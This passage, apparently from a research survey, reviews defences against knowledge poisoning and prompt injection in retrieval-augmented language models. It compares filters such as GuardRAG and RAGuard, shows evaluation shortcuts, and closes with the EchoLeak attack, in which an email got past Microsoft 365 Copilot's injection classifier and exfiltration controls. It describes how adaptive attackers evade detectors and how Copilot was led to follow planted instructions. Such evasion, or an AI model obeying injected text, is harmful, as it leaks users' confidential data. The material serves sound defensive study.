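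Suppose a customer asks which blender is quietest, and the answer changes only when the filter leaves out the seller's description. If the two answers have a similarity of 0.4 and the uncertainty falls by 0.2, the score is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. But the answer would also change if the seller's blender really were the quietest and only this description contained that fact. The uncertainty term should help tell the two cases apart, because false information is supposed to make the model less certain. Kumar and colleagues haven't yet tested the two terms separately.

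The attack success rate was zero in every defended test on Natural Questions, but without any defence it was already only 2.9% to 10.1% for ordinary dense retrievers. Each setting had between 33 and 190 usable questions, and zero successes in 33 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 9%. The false passages were also simple rewrites of genuine ones. Kumar and colleagues didn't test PoisonedRAG or an attacker who knew about the filter, and they exclude prompt injection from their claims.

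The paper acknowledges that the filter can't detect several documents that agree with each other. If three documents repeat the same false claim, removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged, so none of the three gets a high score. Removing documents one after another might help, but the paper doesn't measure this.

The filter would also work poorly in the shop, where the reply recommends three products, because leaving out any recommended blender changes the reply whether or not its seller cheated. With five documents, the filter has to run the generator six times before the final answer, although it can process the five shortened sets together.

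### Groups of similar documents

In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) look for agreement among retrieved documents, which RAGuard misses. Documents written to support the same false answer tend to resemble each other more than legitimate documents on the same subject do.

GuardRAG retrieves ten documents instead of the usual five, removes near-copies and groups the rest by the distance between their embeddings. To choose a cutoff for each question, it sorts the documents' distances to their nearest neighbours and finds the largest gap. In one of the paper's examples, the five injected documents had distances between 0.32 and 0.36, and the next distance was 0.61. The cutoff was halfway across that gap, at 0.49, which put the five injected documents in one group and left every other document on its own.

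GuardRAG considers only groups of at least three documents. It gives each one the score

relevance to the question × log(number of documents + 1) / average distance from the group's centre,

and removes the group with the highest score. It needs no training and doesn't run the generator an extra time.

Jiao and colleagues also tested two attackers who tried to keep their documents from forming a single group. One wrote three documents in one style and two in another. The other had full access to GuardRAG, wrote 15 documents for each question and used feedback from the defence to choose the best five. These are the results for HotpotQA with Llama 2 13B as the generator.

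| Attack | Injected documents removed | Success without GuardRAG | Success with GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 100% | 77% | 6% |
| Two groups of documents | 99% | 76% | 6% |
| Documents chosen with feedback from GuardRAG | 72% | 77% | 23% |

GuardRAG still prevented most of the third attacker's successes, much better than most image detectors did against adaptive attacks. But this attacker only chose from 15 finished documents, and a search that rewrote them in response to the feedback could succeed more often.

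An attacker can also avoid the defence by injecting fewer documents. One or two injected documents can't form a group of three without legitimate documents. CorruptRAG and SilentRetrieval use a single document per question, and the seller edits only one description, so GuardRAG would rarely remove these documents.

Honest documents can also agree with each other, so GuardRAG can remove them by mistake. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to a collection without an attack, GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the honest documents, and the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 72%. In another case, it grouped five false documents with four true ones and removed all nine. The generator still answered correctly, presumably from its training, but it had no documents left to support the answer. A shop that sells many similar quiet blenders might often lose honest documents this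 way.

### Shortcuts in the test data

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) shows that a detector can do well in tests by recognising how the attacks were built. PoisonedRAG copies the target question into every injected passage, so a detector that checked only for the question caught all of these passages on Natural Questions and flagged just 2.5% of clean ones.

Kumar and Sahaym then deleted the question from the injected passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of them in its top ten results, but the simple detector now missed 88%. A published filter, also called RAGuard but unrelated to the one described above, missed 76%, up from 19%.

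Such shortcuts are common. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that eight used attacks containing the question. In five others, the injected text was recognisable by its length or by repetition. Twelve of the 21 didn't report the false positive rate at the threshold the defence used.

A high removal rate doesn't show that a detector can separate false passages from true ones. Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code of a defence called TrustRAG on the five passages retrieved for each of 100 questions, and it removed 99% of PoisonedRAG's passages. But for 86 of the questions, all five passages came from the attacker, so there were no true passages to keep. For 84 questions, TrustRAG left the generator with no text, which prevents the false answer.

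### Choosing the threshold

Many papers summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen clean document. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. But AUROC doesn't depend on the detector's threshold, the score above which it removes a document.

Suppose a detector gives clean documents scores below 0.01 and attacks scores between 0.02 and 0.4. It ranks every attack above every clean document, so its AUROC is 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 it catches none of them. Kumar and Sahaym found nearly the same problem in a detector they had trained. Their injected medical passages were much shorter than the genuine ones, so they padded the injected ones with genuine sentences whose words they had shuffled.

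| Detector and attack | AUROC | Attacks missed at the detector's own threshold | Attacks missed at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published filter, passages with the question | 0.953 | 19.1% | 21.6% |
| Published filter, passages without the question | 0.758 | 76.3% | 79.6% |
| Trained detector, short medical passages | 1.000 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained detector, lengthened medical passages | 0.953 | 98.6% | 32.1% |

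The detectors in the first and last rows have the same AUROC, but one missed a fifth of the attacks and the other missed nearly all of them. Changing the threshold would have fixed much of the trained detector's problem. It wouldn't have helped the published filter much once the question was removed, because the filter had become much worse at telling attacks from clean text.

The experiments used only 40 test questions per collection, and the pipeline had no reranker. The retriever still returned 96% of the lengthened passages, but a reranker might have dropped many of them because most of their text was nonsense. A pipeline with a reranker may therefore stop more of these passages than the detector did alone.

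### Attackers who know about the detector

Failed attacks on image detectors often showed only that the attacks were weak, so tests are most informative when the attacker knows about the defence.

| Defence | Did the attacker know about it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Prompt Guard | No | 96.9% F1 on balanced data |
| CEG-RAG | None mentioned in the abstract | Attack success reduced by 88.74% |
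| RAGuard (July 2026) | No | No successful attacks in small tests |
| ProGRank | Yes | Reported improvement over no defence |
| GuardRAG | Yes | 23% attack success, compared with 77% undefended |
| Kumar and Sahaym's trained detector | Yes | 97.7% of injected documents got past it |

The attacker in the last row removed the question and other typical phrases, matched the length of genuine passages, and then replaced individual words until the detector accepted the text. The attacker could query the detector up to 500 times per document and learned only whether it accepted the text. A seller who can edit a description at will might manage something similar, although the shop's replies reveal less than the detector's decisions.

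The results for GuardRAG and the trained detector aren't directly comparable, because one is the success rate of the whole attack and the other is the pass rate for a single stage. Still, they suggest that detectors differ a lot in how well they withstand an informed attacker. GuardRAG may have done better because the attacker needed several documents to support the same answer, which limits how much those documents can differ. The trained detector relied partly on length and wording, which the attacker could change while keeping the false claim.

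### An email that got past a classifier

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found an attack that passed every stage of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used commercial assistant that can draw on an organisation's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how one email from an outsider to an employee could make Copilot leak confidential data without the employee clicking on anything.

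The email had to get past Microsoft's prompt injection classifier. Copilot then had to retrieve the email, follow the instructions in it and collect other data. Finally, the data had to get past two controls on outgoing content, one that removed links and one that blocked unknown websites. The researchers found a way around each of these controls.

Microsoft published the vulnerability on 11 June 2025. It rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, according to the record reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers and knew of no attack on customers.

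EchoLeak shows that at least one input could pass all the stages of a real product, including a detector. The researchers demonstrated one working attack and didn't measure a success rate, so EchoLeak doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed. They also adapted the email to Copilot's controls, so it might not work on another assistant. Because the attack had to get past every control, Microsoft could stop that email by closing any one of the gaps, but an attacker could still use the others in a new attack.
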